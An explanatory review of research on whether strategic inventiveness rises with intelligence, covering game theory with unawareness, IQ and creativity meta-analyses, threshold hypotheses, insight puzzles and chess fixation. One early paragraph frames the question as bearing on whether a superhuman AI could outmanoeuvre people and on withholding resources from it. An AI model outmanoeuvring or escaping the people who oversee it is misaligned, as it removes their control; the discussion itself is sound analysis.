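# Does strategic inventiveness rise with general intelligence?

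## What the question means and how it could be answered

Strategic inventiveness is the ability to find and successfully use a move or framing that opponents had not considered. It differs from skill within fixed rules. Suppose two coffee roasters on the same street are in a price war. Each week both cut the price of a bag of beans, and the owner who better judges how deep to cut and when to stop comes out ahead through ordinary skill. Then one owner starts selling subscriptions, in which customers pay for three months in advance and get a bag every Friday. The rival can halve its price the next morning with little effect, because the subscribers have already paid and stopped comparing prices.

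The owner with the subscriptions has reframed the contest, which means changing which moves, resources, players or goals decide the outcome. The definition also requires the move to work. An owner who thinks of subscriptions but cannot afford a delivery van, or whose customers would not trust the shop enough to pay three months in advance, gains no advantage from the idea.

Several fields have their own name for this. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for its use in political manipulation. Policy & Politics' *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes one form, in which policy-makers who have failed to persuade anybody win by changing the dimension on which people judge the policy, so that attitudes they already hold work in its favour. In business, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategic Innovation* advises firms to develop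 a different game instead of playing the current one better. Brandenburger and Nalebuff (1995) make the same distinction and give the example of Rupert Murdoch's *New York Post*, which found a convincing way to show what a price war would cost without launching one. For students of game theory, Bonatti (2015) lists things a player might change, which are the payoffs, the available moves, their order, the room for retaliation, and how much to leave to chance.

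Game theory long left out such surprises because its standard models assume that every player knows every possible move. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who complained in 1972 that this assumption removes surprise, which he thought the most powerful element in war. Schipper instead models games in which a player may be unaware that a move exists. In his simplest example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She thinks the agent has two possible actions, and delegating would be better for her whichever he chose. He also has a third, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates and he takes the third action, and both have chosen rationally given what they knew. The manager had never thought of the third action, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Schipper distinguishes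 learning, which discards possibilities, from discovery, which adds them.

The next time they meet, she does the job herself. This kind of surprise works once on a given opponent, so anyone who wins repeatedly by invention has to keep inventing. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) gives an example from finance, where using an investment strategy makes others aware of it. The paper also allows for players who suspect that an opponent has moves they cannot name. In Schipper's example, though, the agent knows the third action from the start. How people first think of such a move, and whether more intelligent people do so more often, are questions for psychology.

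The answer also bears on whether a superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre people. If inventiveness keeps rising with intelligence, such a system might win by moves nobody had thought to guard against. If it levels off, or depends mainly on position and resources, then withholding money, contacts and authority from the system protects people better. It is disputed whether evidence about humans extends to superhuman intelligence. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* treats real-world strategic skill as a broad family of abilities that depend on the situation, and counts an AI agent as strategically superhuman only when it acts more effectively than the best groups of humans.

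### Intelligence, IQ and correlation

In 1904, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind this pattern. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite a re-analysis of more than 400 studies that found the pattern in every one. g accounts for around 40% of the differences in people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and measurement error. Nobody knows what causes g, but a person's standing on it is fairly stable, with scores at age 11 correlating at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80.

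Researchers usually report g as IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Scores follow a bell-shaped curve, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average. About 1 person in 44 scores above 130, and about 1 in 740 above 145. IQ points show how rare a score is, not an amount of intelligence, so a person who scores 150 is not 50% more intelligent than a person who scores 100.

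A correlation, r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together, and its square is the share of variance they have in common. If someone is z standard deviations above average on one measure, the best guess is that they are r times z standard deviations above average on the other. Suppose strategic inventiveness could be measured and its correlation with IQ were 0.3. A person with an IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above average, so the best guess would be that they are 0.9 standard deviations above average in inventiveness, ahead of about four people in five.

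If both measures follow a bell curve, the same correlation gives a person with an IQ of 145 about a 12% chance of being among the most inventive 1 in 44, compared with less than 2% for a person of average IQ. That is roughly a sevenfold increase, yet the average IQ within that most inventive group would be only about 111. People could therefore accurately cite the same data to argue that intelligence is decisive, using the sevenfold figure, or that it isn't, using the average of 111.

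### Four shapes the relation could take

The reading rule assumes that strategic inventiveness rises with general intelligence in a straight line. The relation might not be linear, and for people (or machines) far above average, its shape matters more than the size of the correlation.

| Shape | What happens as IQ rises | What a researcher would find |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Every 15 points go with the same gain in inventiveness | A straight line fits as well as any curve |
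| Threshold | Gains stop, or nearly stop, at a particular level | Two lines with a bend between them fit better than one, and the bend falls in about the same place in different samples |
| Plateau | Gains shrink gradually until they are negligible | A smoothly flattening curve fits best, with no single bend |
| Accelerating rise | Every 15 points go with a larger gain than the last | The curve steepens, and people at the very top outdo the merely bright by more than a straight line predicts |

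The threshold is the most familiar of these, because of a long-running claim that intelligence helps creativity only up to about IQ 120. People often confuse it with a different pattern, in which intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, so that high achievement is rare without it but not guaranteed by it. A graph of that pattern is a triangle, with low achievers at every level of intelligence and high achievers only at higher levels. Average achievement can still rise in a straight line through the triangle. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, recount that J. P. Guilford, the psychologist whom many credit with the threshold idea, and a colleague found triangular plots for 20 of 25 verbal tasks. None of the tasks showed a break in the line.

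The shapes are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The oldest method is to split the sample at IQ 120 and compare the correlations below and above the split. Weiss and colleagues object that theory gives no reason to split there. They also object that the upper group is usually small, varies less, and faces too few hard questions to separate its members reliably. These features of the upper group weaken its correlation whether or not a threshold exists.

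Careless test-takers can also produce a false threshold. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, simulated 400 people whose true intelligence and true creativity were unrelated. They then lowered each person's two scores by a common factor, small for most people and large for a few, to represent illness or lack of effort. The observed scores correlated at 0.31, with a statistically significant bend at IQ 120. The correlation was clearly positive below the bend and absent above it. This false bend appeared even though the analysis searched for a bend instead of assuming one, which is the better method.

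Strategic success may rise faster and faster with general intelligence even if strategic ability does not. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability and adult finances*, found an accelerating curve for savings. They used a British cohort born in a single week of 1970, with ability tests at age 10 and savings at age 46. They fitted a curve and dropped its bends one at a time until only those with statistical support remained. Savings rose at an increasing rate with ability, but the evidence for the curve fell short of significance once they allowed for household income. Early advantages could easily produce a similar curve in strategic success, since a win brings money and contacts that help with the next one.

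*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* pooled data on 48,558 people from four cohorts in the United States and Britain. It found that intelligence had mostly linear effects on ordinary life outcomes, with no level beyond which higher scores stopped helping. A steady rise is therefore a sensible starting guess for strategic inventiveness, but only a guess, because schooling, work and health are mostly not contests in which one person wins by surprising another.

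### How selection hides and invents causes

Most of the people whose strategic inventions anybody has written down were already unusual: officers, founders, ministers, scientists. This causes trouble in both directions.

A correlation weakens when researchers observe only a narrow range of one variable, an effect called range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (Kulikowski and Ganzach, 2024) gives the example of college students, who differ less in intelligence than the population does, so intelligence looks like a poor predictor of their later success. The imaginary correlation of 0.3 would drop to about 0.1 in a profession whose members' IQs have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 15.

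A related problem can arise even when the range is wide. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) found no correlation between height and contribution to winning among 540 NBA basketball players, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3. Height obviously helps in basketball, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being exceptional at nearly everything else, while a very tall one can get in largely on height. Among those who get in, the two advantages cancel out. In the paper's simulations of university admissions, turning away even 5% of applicants could distort the result. Statisticians can correct for range restriction, but Huber and colleagues know of no correction for this effect. So if intelligence helps people become generals, a study that finds no link between IQ and success among generals does not show that intelligence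 is useless to them.

Selection on success means studying only winners, which hides how many equally able people failed. *Strategic Innovation* opens with eight companies that broke into established markets, among them Canon, Apple and Starbucks, and all eight did well. Imagine that 100 firms try something equally odd, and that it makes 20 of them rich and bankrupts 80. A writer who arrives ten years later finds 20 thriving eccentrics and concludes that eccentricity pays. Inventive strategies are probably more exposed to this error than cautious ones, because their results vary more. (The article does warn, in a note, against underestimating luck, good timing and outside events.)

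Knowing about the problem does not seem to prevent it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful firms whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and then had them bet on a new firm. The stories created false beliefs even though readers acknowledged that the examples were biased. When failures are out of sight, "almost any feature of interest can appear to be associated with success", in the researchers' words, quoted by Penn Today.

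### Working without a test

No accepted test of strategic inventiveness exists. The closest is a test of divergent thinking, which means producing many different and unusual answers to an open question, such as new uses for a household object. Corazza and Lubart (2020), in *Intelligence and Creativity*, point out that a person can excel at this and still be bad at formulating problems, extracting value from an original idea, or putting it into practice. Such a test also involves no opponent. IQ tests fall short because most of their questions are what Corazza and Lubart call "tight", meaning that they have a single correct answer, rather than "loose", meaning that many answers could serve. A price war is also fairly tight, but a company can loosen it by selling a subscription.

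The evidence therefore has to come partly from the components of the ability: producing options, restructuring a problem, anticipating opponents, getting into a position to act, and being lucky. Researchers have studied each of these, some of them very well. Combining the findings is difficult because the components may multiply rather than add, as traits do in Huber and colleagues' simulation of students. A simulated student with an 80% chance of being good enough on each of two traits, and 90% on each of two more, finishes the degree only 52% of the time. If strategic invention works like that, people who are good at producing ideas will achieve little with them if they are never in a position to influence decisions.

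The remaining evidence comes from proxies, meaning outcomes that somebody has recorded and that overlap with strategic inventiveness:

- **Patents.** *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* counts them, with publications and university tenure, among the rare creative achievements that early test scores predict. They are countable and they require novelty. But a patent does not show that its holder beat anyone, and a new coalition or a flanking march would never earn one. Patents also favour people with technical jobs and employers who pay the lawyers.
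- **High office.** A prime minister or chief executive has certainly won contests. The office does not reveal how. Seniority, family, likeability and plain competence under the existing rules all lead there, and the adviser who thought of the winning move may hold no office at all.
- **Eminence.** Fame at least requires that an invention counted, which brings it closer to the definition than a patent is. It also depends on who kept the records and who promoted the work, and a commander may collect the credit for a subordinate's plan. Corazza and Lubart mention Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime and owed his later fame to the exhibitions that his brother's widow organised. A historian who ranked painters by eminence in 1890 would have left him out.

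## Intelligence and the production of unusual ideas

Surprising an opponent requires thinking of something unexpected. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how well people produce options, mostly by asking them for other uses for a household object, and have correlated the scores with IQ hundreds of times. The correlation is usually positive and modest, and researchers have argued far more about the shape of the relationship than about its direction or size.

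### How the tests work

The most common divergent-thinking test is the Alternate Uses Task, in which participants have a few minutes to list creative uses for a named object, such as a brick. Building a wall would score low. *The Road to Creative Achievement* (Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) gives a better answer, using it for a karate demonstration. In other tasks, participants aren't given an object and instead list, for example, things that can make noise.

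Fluency is the number of ideas a person produces, and originality, which is harder to score, is how creative those ideas are. Researchers used to count the answers that nobody else in the sample had given, but anyone who writes a long list will include a few of those, and an answer that is unique among 50 people may be common among 500. Many researchers now use human judges. Jauk and colleagues gave 297 adults two minutes per object to think of uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer, along with three tasks of the other kind. The participants picked their own best ideas, and four judges rated the top three from 1 (not creative) to 4 (very creative).

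Fluency and originality scores can rank people differently. Someone who says a brick could be used to build a wall, a garage, a shed, a chimney or a barbecue scores 5 for fluency but really has only one idea. Someone who suggests only grinding the brick into pigment scores 1, though the idea is more original. Originality is nearer to strategic inventiveness, because a contestant needs only one move that the opponent has missed.

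### How strong the relation is

A 2005 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by the psychologist Kim found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking, which means that the two share 3% of their variance. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, Gerwig and colleagues (2021) pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an average correlation of 0.25.

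The higher figure reflects a correction for chance variation in test scores, which Gerwig and colleagues made and Kim did not. It does not mean that the link has strengthened. Chance variation weakens correlations, so the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. With typical reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.79, an observed 0.19 becomes 0.24. Without the correction, the studies from Kim's period average 0.19, and the later ones are no different.

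How researchers run the test seems to matter more than which part of intelligence they measure. Fluid reasoning, which people use on new problems, correlated with divergent thinking no more strongly than stored knowledge did. But the correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking reached 0.31 to 0.37 under the most favourable conditions, such as when researchers told people to be creative, scored originality, and ran the session like a test. For fluency alone, meaning the number of ideas, it was 0.20. When researchers presented the task as a game, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. One explanation Gerwig and colleagues consider is that students try harder when they expect somebody to mark their answers. A price war is presumably more like the test than the game, because both sides badly want to win.

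Most of the participants were at school or university. The correlation rose by about 0.10 for every ten years of a sample's average age, so it may be higher among people old enough to run a company or an army. (The meta-analysis itself warns against reading differences between samples as differences between individuals.)

Studies that use latent variables find even larger correlations. A latent variable is what several tests have in common, as estimated by a statistical model. For example, a participant who works in a hair salon will do unusually well on the hairdryer but no better than anyone else on the can and the knife. A simple average keeps a third of her advantage. A latent-variable model removes most of it, because it does not show up in the other tasks, and also removes random error. A 1965 study of 151 children reported a correlation of only 0.09, and early researchers took creativity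 and intelligence to be separate abilities. A later re-analysis of the same children with latent variables found 0.22. Weiss and colleagues list more recent values from 0.40 to 0.51, and Gerwig and colleagues cite one of 0.63. Some of these studies also told people to be creative and had judges rate the quality of ideas, which raises the correlation whether or not latent variables are used.

The latent values are better for a theory of how the mind works. The 0.19 figure is more realistic for predicting whether a particular person will come up with a good idea on a particular occasion, because luck and odd bits of expertise also affect the result.

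Benedek, Jauk and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control*, review several experiments on why intelligence might help people produce unusual ideas. People asked to think of uses for an object tend to start with ones they remember and only later work out new ones. In one experiment, half the participants learned to take the object apart in their heads when they got stuck and find uses for the pieces. Fluid reasoning predicted the creativity of ideas more strongly in that half than in the other, so intelligence seems to help people carry out a demanding method once they have it. In another experiment, the more intelligent participants gave creative answers from the start, while the rest began with obvious ones and improved as they went. If that holds outside the laboratory, intelligence should matter most when a contestant has minutes to respond and less when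 there are months, but this is very uncertain because the experiments themselves lasted minutes.

### From test scores to achievements

Creative achievement, meaning work that other people have recognised, correlates with intelligence a little more weakly. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies and 21,748 people, and found an average of 0.16, or about 0.21 after a rough correction for unreliable measurement. The average was 0.19 for science, 0.09 for the arts and 0.06 for everyday creativity, which included cooking and humour.

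Most of these studies used a questionnaire on which people tick the level they have reached in each of ten fields, from no training up to awards and published work. The participants' average age was 27, which is young to have achieved much, and the meta-analysis left out studies of gifted students. It therefore says little about exceptional achievement. (Patents among the very able are a separate body of evidence.)

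An older meta-analysis by Kim reported a mean correlation of 0.37 for leadership, the field closest to strategy. This was easily the highest of any field, but it was based on only four correlations, and the same analysis put science at 0.06, less than a third of the newer estimate. These problems make the leadership figure unreliable.

### What a correlation of 0.25 amounts to

If both abilities follow a bell curve, the best guess for a person with an IQ of 130 is half a standard deviation above average in divergent thinking, ahead of about 69% of people. They would be better at divergent thinking than a person with an IQ of 100 about 64% of the time. The gap is wider at the extremes, as the table shows for three sizes of correlation.

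| Correlation | Chance of being in the top 1% for divergent thinking at IQ 100 | The same chance at IQ 130 | Ratio | Average IQ of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (Kim) | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.4 | 107 |
| 0.25 (Gerwig and colleagues) | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.6 | 110 |
| 0.40 (a recent latent-variable value) | 0.6% | 4.8% | 8.6 | 116 |

If the correlation between IQ and producing unusual ideas is 0.25, a person with an IQ of 130 has a 3% chance of being in the top 1% for producing such ideas, about 3.6 times the average person's chance. Because few people have an IQ that high, they would make up fewer than one in ten of that top 1%. A company looking for unusual ideas would do better to hire on IQ than at random, but if it hired only people above 130 it would miss most of the best candidates.

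### The threshold hypothesis

All of this assumes that the production of unusual ideas rises linearly with intelligence. If intelligence stopped helping at IQ 120, a person at 145 would have no advantage over one at 120, and the table would be wrong for high scores, the range of most interest to the question about superior minds.

Guilford wrote that a high IQ was "almost a necessary condition" for high divergent-thinking ability, but not a sufficient one. According to Weiss and colleagues, later researchers turned this into the threshold hypothesis. Guilford rejected that hypothesis in 1973, after two studies with 45 divergent-thinking tests.

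In the triangular graphs that he found, the spread of scores widens as IQ rises. This lowers the correlation at high IQs even where the average score keeps climbing, so the weaker correlation is easy to mistake for a plateau in the average. In any case, Kim's 2005 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.24 below IQ 120 and 0.20 above it, a small difference that chance could easily produce.

The most interesting evidence for thresholds comes from the 297 adults asked about cans and hairdryers. In a separate 2013 analysis of them, Jauk and his colleagues searched for the best-fitting bend instead of assuming one at IQ 120. Benedek and colleagues report that the bend came at IQ 86 for fluency and 119 for average originality. A laxer standard of originality gave a bend at about 100, and the analysis found no bend for creative achievement.

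The threshold therefore rises as the criterion gets harder, and eventually disappears. This seems to happen because the easier tests can't distinguish among the most able participants, not because intelligence stops being useful. A spelling test made up of short words would also show a threshold. Winning a contest by invention is harder than anything these participants had to do, so even if the thresholds are real, they give no reason to expect one in such contests.

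The thresholds may not be real. Sorjonen and colleagues, whose simulation produced a false threshold at IQ 120, suspected this partly because of this study's graphs. A few participants had measured IQs of around 60 and very low creativity scores, which is odd in a group recruited through a newspaper notice and a university mailing list. Perhaps some of them came for the fee and did not try. In the simulation, false thresholds were especially common in large samples, so collecting more data does not solve the problem. When the careless test-takers were left out, false thresholds appeared in fewer than 5% of runs. Low effort would also explain why achievement showed no bend, since ticking a box about having sold a painting takes much less effort than thinking up 15 uses for a hairdryer.

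Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold in two other datasets, of 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20 and 438 adults. They checked whether the scatter around the line or the structure of the creativity scores changed with IQ, and whether two lines fitted better than one. They found no threshold by any method and recommended abandoning the idea. That recommendation goes slightly further than their data allow, because only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other had IQs above 120. But in *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?*, Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues (2024) studied 854 children, 238 of them with IQs above 130, and also found no significant breakpoint for total IQ.

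In small samples, an estimated breakpoint can fall almost anywhere. In *Unravelling the tapestry*, Repeykova, Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy (2025) tested 53 students in Russia and 53 in the United Arab Emirates. The breakpoint was 128 in the Russian sample, with only nine students above it, and 100 in the UAE sample, with only four below it. The overall correlation between intelligence and creativity was negative, contrary to most of the literature. The paper advises caution about the breakpoints, though others have since cited them as possible signs of a cultural difference.

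*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest single study of this question covered here. It used data on 9,358 Hong Kong students aged 6 to 20 who had joined an enrichment programme. The students took a test of fluid reasoning and listed uses for a newspaper, a square or a pen. The researchers found no significant bend at IQ 120 in the relationship between IQ and the number of uses listed. The best-fitting bend was at 102. Below it, ten extra IQ points went with about one more use. Above it, they went with about 0.3 more, a much flatter but still positive slope. At that rate, a student with an IQ of 142 would list about one more use than a student at 102, when the average was between 11 and 12.

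Chiang and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, and the bend held up when they resampled the data and when they fitted smooth curves instead of straight lines. But there are reasons for caution. Two lines beat one by only about 2 points on the index they used to choose between models, and they treat a difference of 6 to 10 as strong. The average IQ in the sample was 120, so if scores followed a bell curve, only about a tenth of the students were below 102. In an enrichment programme, a score that low may mean that the child was ill, confused or not trying, and resampling would not remove that problem. The bend also moved with age, from an IQ of about 110 in children under 10 to about 95 in the late teens. Finally, the test measured how many ideas students produced, not how good they were.

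This evidence does not support a special break at IQ 120, though the number of ideas may rise more slowly once intelligence is around average. For originality, the evidence is mixed but mostly favours a straight line, and for achievement, the Austrian data showed no bend. Some researchers have tried to save the threshold by adding conditions. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes that the relation depends on other characteristics, including openness to experience. That may well be true of creativity, but Weiss and colleagues object that each added condition gives researchers another way to find a threshold if they want one.

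### Whether intelligence is necessary

Guilford's original claim requires a different test, called necessary condition analysis. Researchers plot IQ along the bottom of a graph and creativity up the side, draw a ceiling across the highest points, and measure how much of the graph lies empty above it. People with low IQs and high creativity would appear in the upper left corner, so a large empty space there suggests that low intelligence rules out high creativity. Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, applied the method to eight studies with a total of 12,255 people. They found the same pattern throughout and concluded that the evidence clearly supports intelligence as a necessary condition for creativity.

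Finding nobody in a sample with both a low IQ and a very high divergent thinking score is weak evidence that divergent thinking requires a minimum level of intelligence. Among 1,000 people, about 23 will have an IQ below 70, and 10 will be in the top 1% for divergent thinking. Because both groups are small, even without such a minimum they would have no members in common about 80% of the time if the two abilities were unrelated, and about 97% of the time if the correlation were 0.25.

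The method's significance test checks whether the empty space is larger than it would be if the two measures were unrelated. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) argue in *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace* that this test is too easy to pass, because any ordinary correlation enlarges the empty space. They propose simulating many datasets with the same correlation but no necessity, and claiming a necessary condition only if the real empty space is larger than the simulated ones. They tried this on a study of 1,384 French workers, in which openness and confidence in one's own creativity had appeared necessary for creativity at work, and found that every effect was smaller than the correlations alone would produce.

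Those data contained no IQ scores, so the critique does not refute the result from the eight studies, but it does show the stricter test that result would have to pass. The minimum levels also vary with the task. With the same method, Dechaume and colleagues found that children needed a certain mental speed to score highly on producing many ideas, but a certain total IQ or level of fluid reasoning to score highly on integrating ideas. Until someone runs the stricter test on IQ, it is safest to read "necessary but not sufficient" as describing only that very high divergent-thinking scores are rare among people with low IQs. A modest correlation is enough to produce that pattern.

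### From a brick to a strategy

Naming uses for a brick, a test of divergent thinking, is very different from devising a strategy. The closest we have to a measure of this gap is the correlation between divergent thinking and creative achievement, which Jauk and colleagues cite from an earlier meta-analysis as 0.22. Even that correlation concerns achievements such as selling a painting or publishing a discovery, which usually involve no opponent.

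Producing ideas does not seem to be the main way intelligence leads to achievement. If intelligence helped only by raising people's scores on tests of idea production, its correlation with achievement should be about 0.19 times 0.22, or 0.04. The observed correlation is 0.16. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that most of the link runs through something the tests do not measure.

In the study of the 297 adults, openness to experience and divergent thinking predicted how many creative things people did, such as writing poems or designing costumes, and doing more of them predicted recognised achievement. Intelligence predicted how much people achieved but not how much they did, and the link between activity and achievement varied with intelligence. Jauk and colleagues suggest that intelligence helps turn creative activity into something that others acknowledge, perhaps because this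 takes planning and long elaboration. All the data came from a single session, so the order of causes is an assumption. But follow-ups of people originally tested by the psychologist E. Paul Torrance found a similar pattern. After 50 years, divergent thinking was associated with personal achievements, while publicly recognised ones depended on the combination of divergent thinking and intelligence. Recognition is not the same as strategic success, but it is closer to a measure of whether an idea worked than a list of uses is.

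The test also spares people much of the work a strategist has to do. They are given the object, told that there is something to find, and asked to be creative. Nobody tells the owner of a coffee shop in a price war to list other ways of selling beans. She has to notice the question herself while busy with next week's price, then reject nearly all her answers and stake money on one, whereas a test taker loses nothing by suggesting a bad use for a brick.

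The figure for strategic inventiveness could therefore be higher or lower than 0.25. Working out which of 20 ideas would succeed against a particular rival probably depends more on intelligence than listing the ideas does. Strategic inventiveness also requires knowing the trade and being willing to look foolish in front of others in it, and these probably depend on intelligence less than listing ideas does.

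## Seeing a problem differently: reasoning, expertise and outsiders

Restructuring means solving a problem by representing it differently, rather than searching harder within the first representation. A shop owner in a price war could think of fifty discounts without thinking of a subscription, because every discount assumes that customers choose a shop afresh each week. Dropping that assumption would be restructuring, the mental step closest to reframing a contest. Performance on laboratory puzzles that require restructuring correlates with intelligence far more strongly than divergent thinking does. Outside the laboratory, experience and distance from a field also seem to matter, but the main studies of these did not measure intelligence.

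### One puzzle, step by step

Matchsticks form the false Roman numeral equation III = III + III. The task is to make it true by moving one stick.

Most people first represent this as ordinary arithmetic, in which only the numbers can change. They move a stick from one number to another and get, for example, 4 = 2 + 3, which is close but wrong. After a few more attempts they reach an impasse and repeat failed moves or just stare at the table. Persisting with these moves won't help, because the three numbers contain nine sticks and an odd total can't be divided into two equal sides.

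Solving this requires dropping the assumption that the signs are fixed. The plus sign is also made of sticks, one upright and one flat. Laying the upright stick flat beneath the other turns the plus into a second equals sign, and the equation becomes III = III = III, which is true.

The last step takes a second, but it takes longer to give up an unstated rule that most solvers don't know they are following. Coffee subscriptions are similar, because nothing in the coffee trade ever required people to pay for one bag at a time.

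### Whether insight is a separate ability

Psychologists call these puzzles insight problems because the answer often seems to come suddenly. This suggests that something other than deliberate reasoning produces it. If so, people with ordinary IQs might be brilliant at restructuring a problem, and a very intelligent opponent would have no special advantage at it.

The best evidence against this comes from Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018), in *Much Ado About Aha!*, who gave 318 adults 40 insight problems (including matchstick puzzles), four tests of fluid reasoning, and 13 tests of working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Insight and reasoning shared 84.6% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.92. Working memory predicted 51.8% of the variance in insight and explained nearly all of the link between insight and reasoning. The link between working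 memory and insight was equally strong whether or not people reported a flash of insight, and it was linear across the whole range of ability.

The 0.92 is a latent-variable value, so the fairer comparison is with the recent latent-variable values for divergent thinking, which start at about 0.40, rather than with the overall average of 0.25. The difference is still large. If a person is two standard deviations above average in reasoning, the best guess is that they are ahead of 79% of people on the other measure when the correlation is 0.40, and 97% when it is 0.92.

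Earlier studies found much weaker links. *Insightful Imagery is Related to Working Memory Updating* describes one that found a correlation of 0.23 between memory span and performance on a carefully chosen set of insight problems. In another, people counted computer tones while they worked, which interfered with analytical problems but not with insight problems. The paper attributes much of the inconsistency to poor methods. A single insight problem is a bad measure, since anyone who has seen the trick before solves it at once. Using 40 problems averages out much of that luck.

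DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) raise a theoretical objection in *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators*, a reply to an earlier paper by Chuderski and Jastrzębski. They argue that substantial evidence shows people sometimes reach insight more easily when they exert less mental control. This is plausible, because someone who can hold a complicated plan in mind may keep working at a hopeless one. They think insight draws on both controlled thinking and looser association, in a balance that depends on the person and the situation. But if strong working memory were often a handicap, the line should flatten or turn down among the most able, and in the 318 adults it did not.

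Insight may still involve more than reasoning. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* cites a study in which insight problems were as closely related to working memory as other problems were, but only insight problems were related to divergent thinking and "breaking the frame". That would make insight mostly reasoning, plus some willingness to abandon a starting point.

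More intelligent people are much better at restructuring a puzzle they have been set, and there is no sign of a plateau. It is less clear how far this carries over to strategy. Insight problems have a single correct answer and, as in tests of divergent thinking, people know there is something to find. The obvious approach to an insight problem fails, whereas in a real contest it often works well enough. Insight problems may correlate so highly with reasoning tests partly because they are reasoning tests with a misleading start. Researchers have rarely checked whether people who are good at insight problems do more creative work elsewhere.

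### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

The matchstick puzzle relies on an assumption that people have held since primary school. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that a few minutes of practice can hinder people in a similar way. His volunteers had to measure out water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

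The same method solved all five practice problems. It also solved the next two, but these had a much shorter solution too. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for instance, a person can subtract 23 and two 3s from 49, or subtract 3 from 23. More than 80% of the volunteers missed the short solution. They then got a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice problems.

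This is fixation, the failure to see a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. Solving five jar problems doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They showed 34 players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position allowed a "smothered mate" in five moves, a pattern that young players learn early, in which the attacker gives up the queen to trap the king behind its own pieces. It also allowed a less familiar checkmate in three moves.

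Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop on a different square, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. The researchers showed only this second position to 24 weaker players, to find out how hard the three-move mate was to find. The ratings in the table are on a scale where the average graded player scores 1500 and the standard deviation is 200.

| Players | Average rating | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was impossible |
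|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | Not tested | 0% |

Every candidate master could find the three-move mate, but none did while the familiar smothered mate was available. Its presence lowered their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, whom they would beat almost every time in a real game.

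All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, so laziness doesn't explain why some missed the shorter solution. Those who found it typically took 7 to 10 seconds, and those who didn't gave up after 8 or 9. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, greatly underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

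Only six grandmasters took part, but two further experiments gave similar results. One used four positions that were more ordinary, where the familiar move was good but another was better. International masters and grandmasters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. The last experiment tested long-term plans, which are closer to strategy. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position in which a standard plan works, then one in which a small change makes it fail, and all of them got both right. In a third position the small change was still there, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, but none of the seven weaker players did, though most mentioned the plan and rejected it.

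Eye movements help explain why looking further did so little good. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that a player's first idea directs attention towards information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even while players believe they are looking for alternatives. A strategist who tries to think again may therefore keep examining the same part of the problem.

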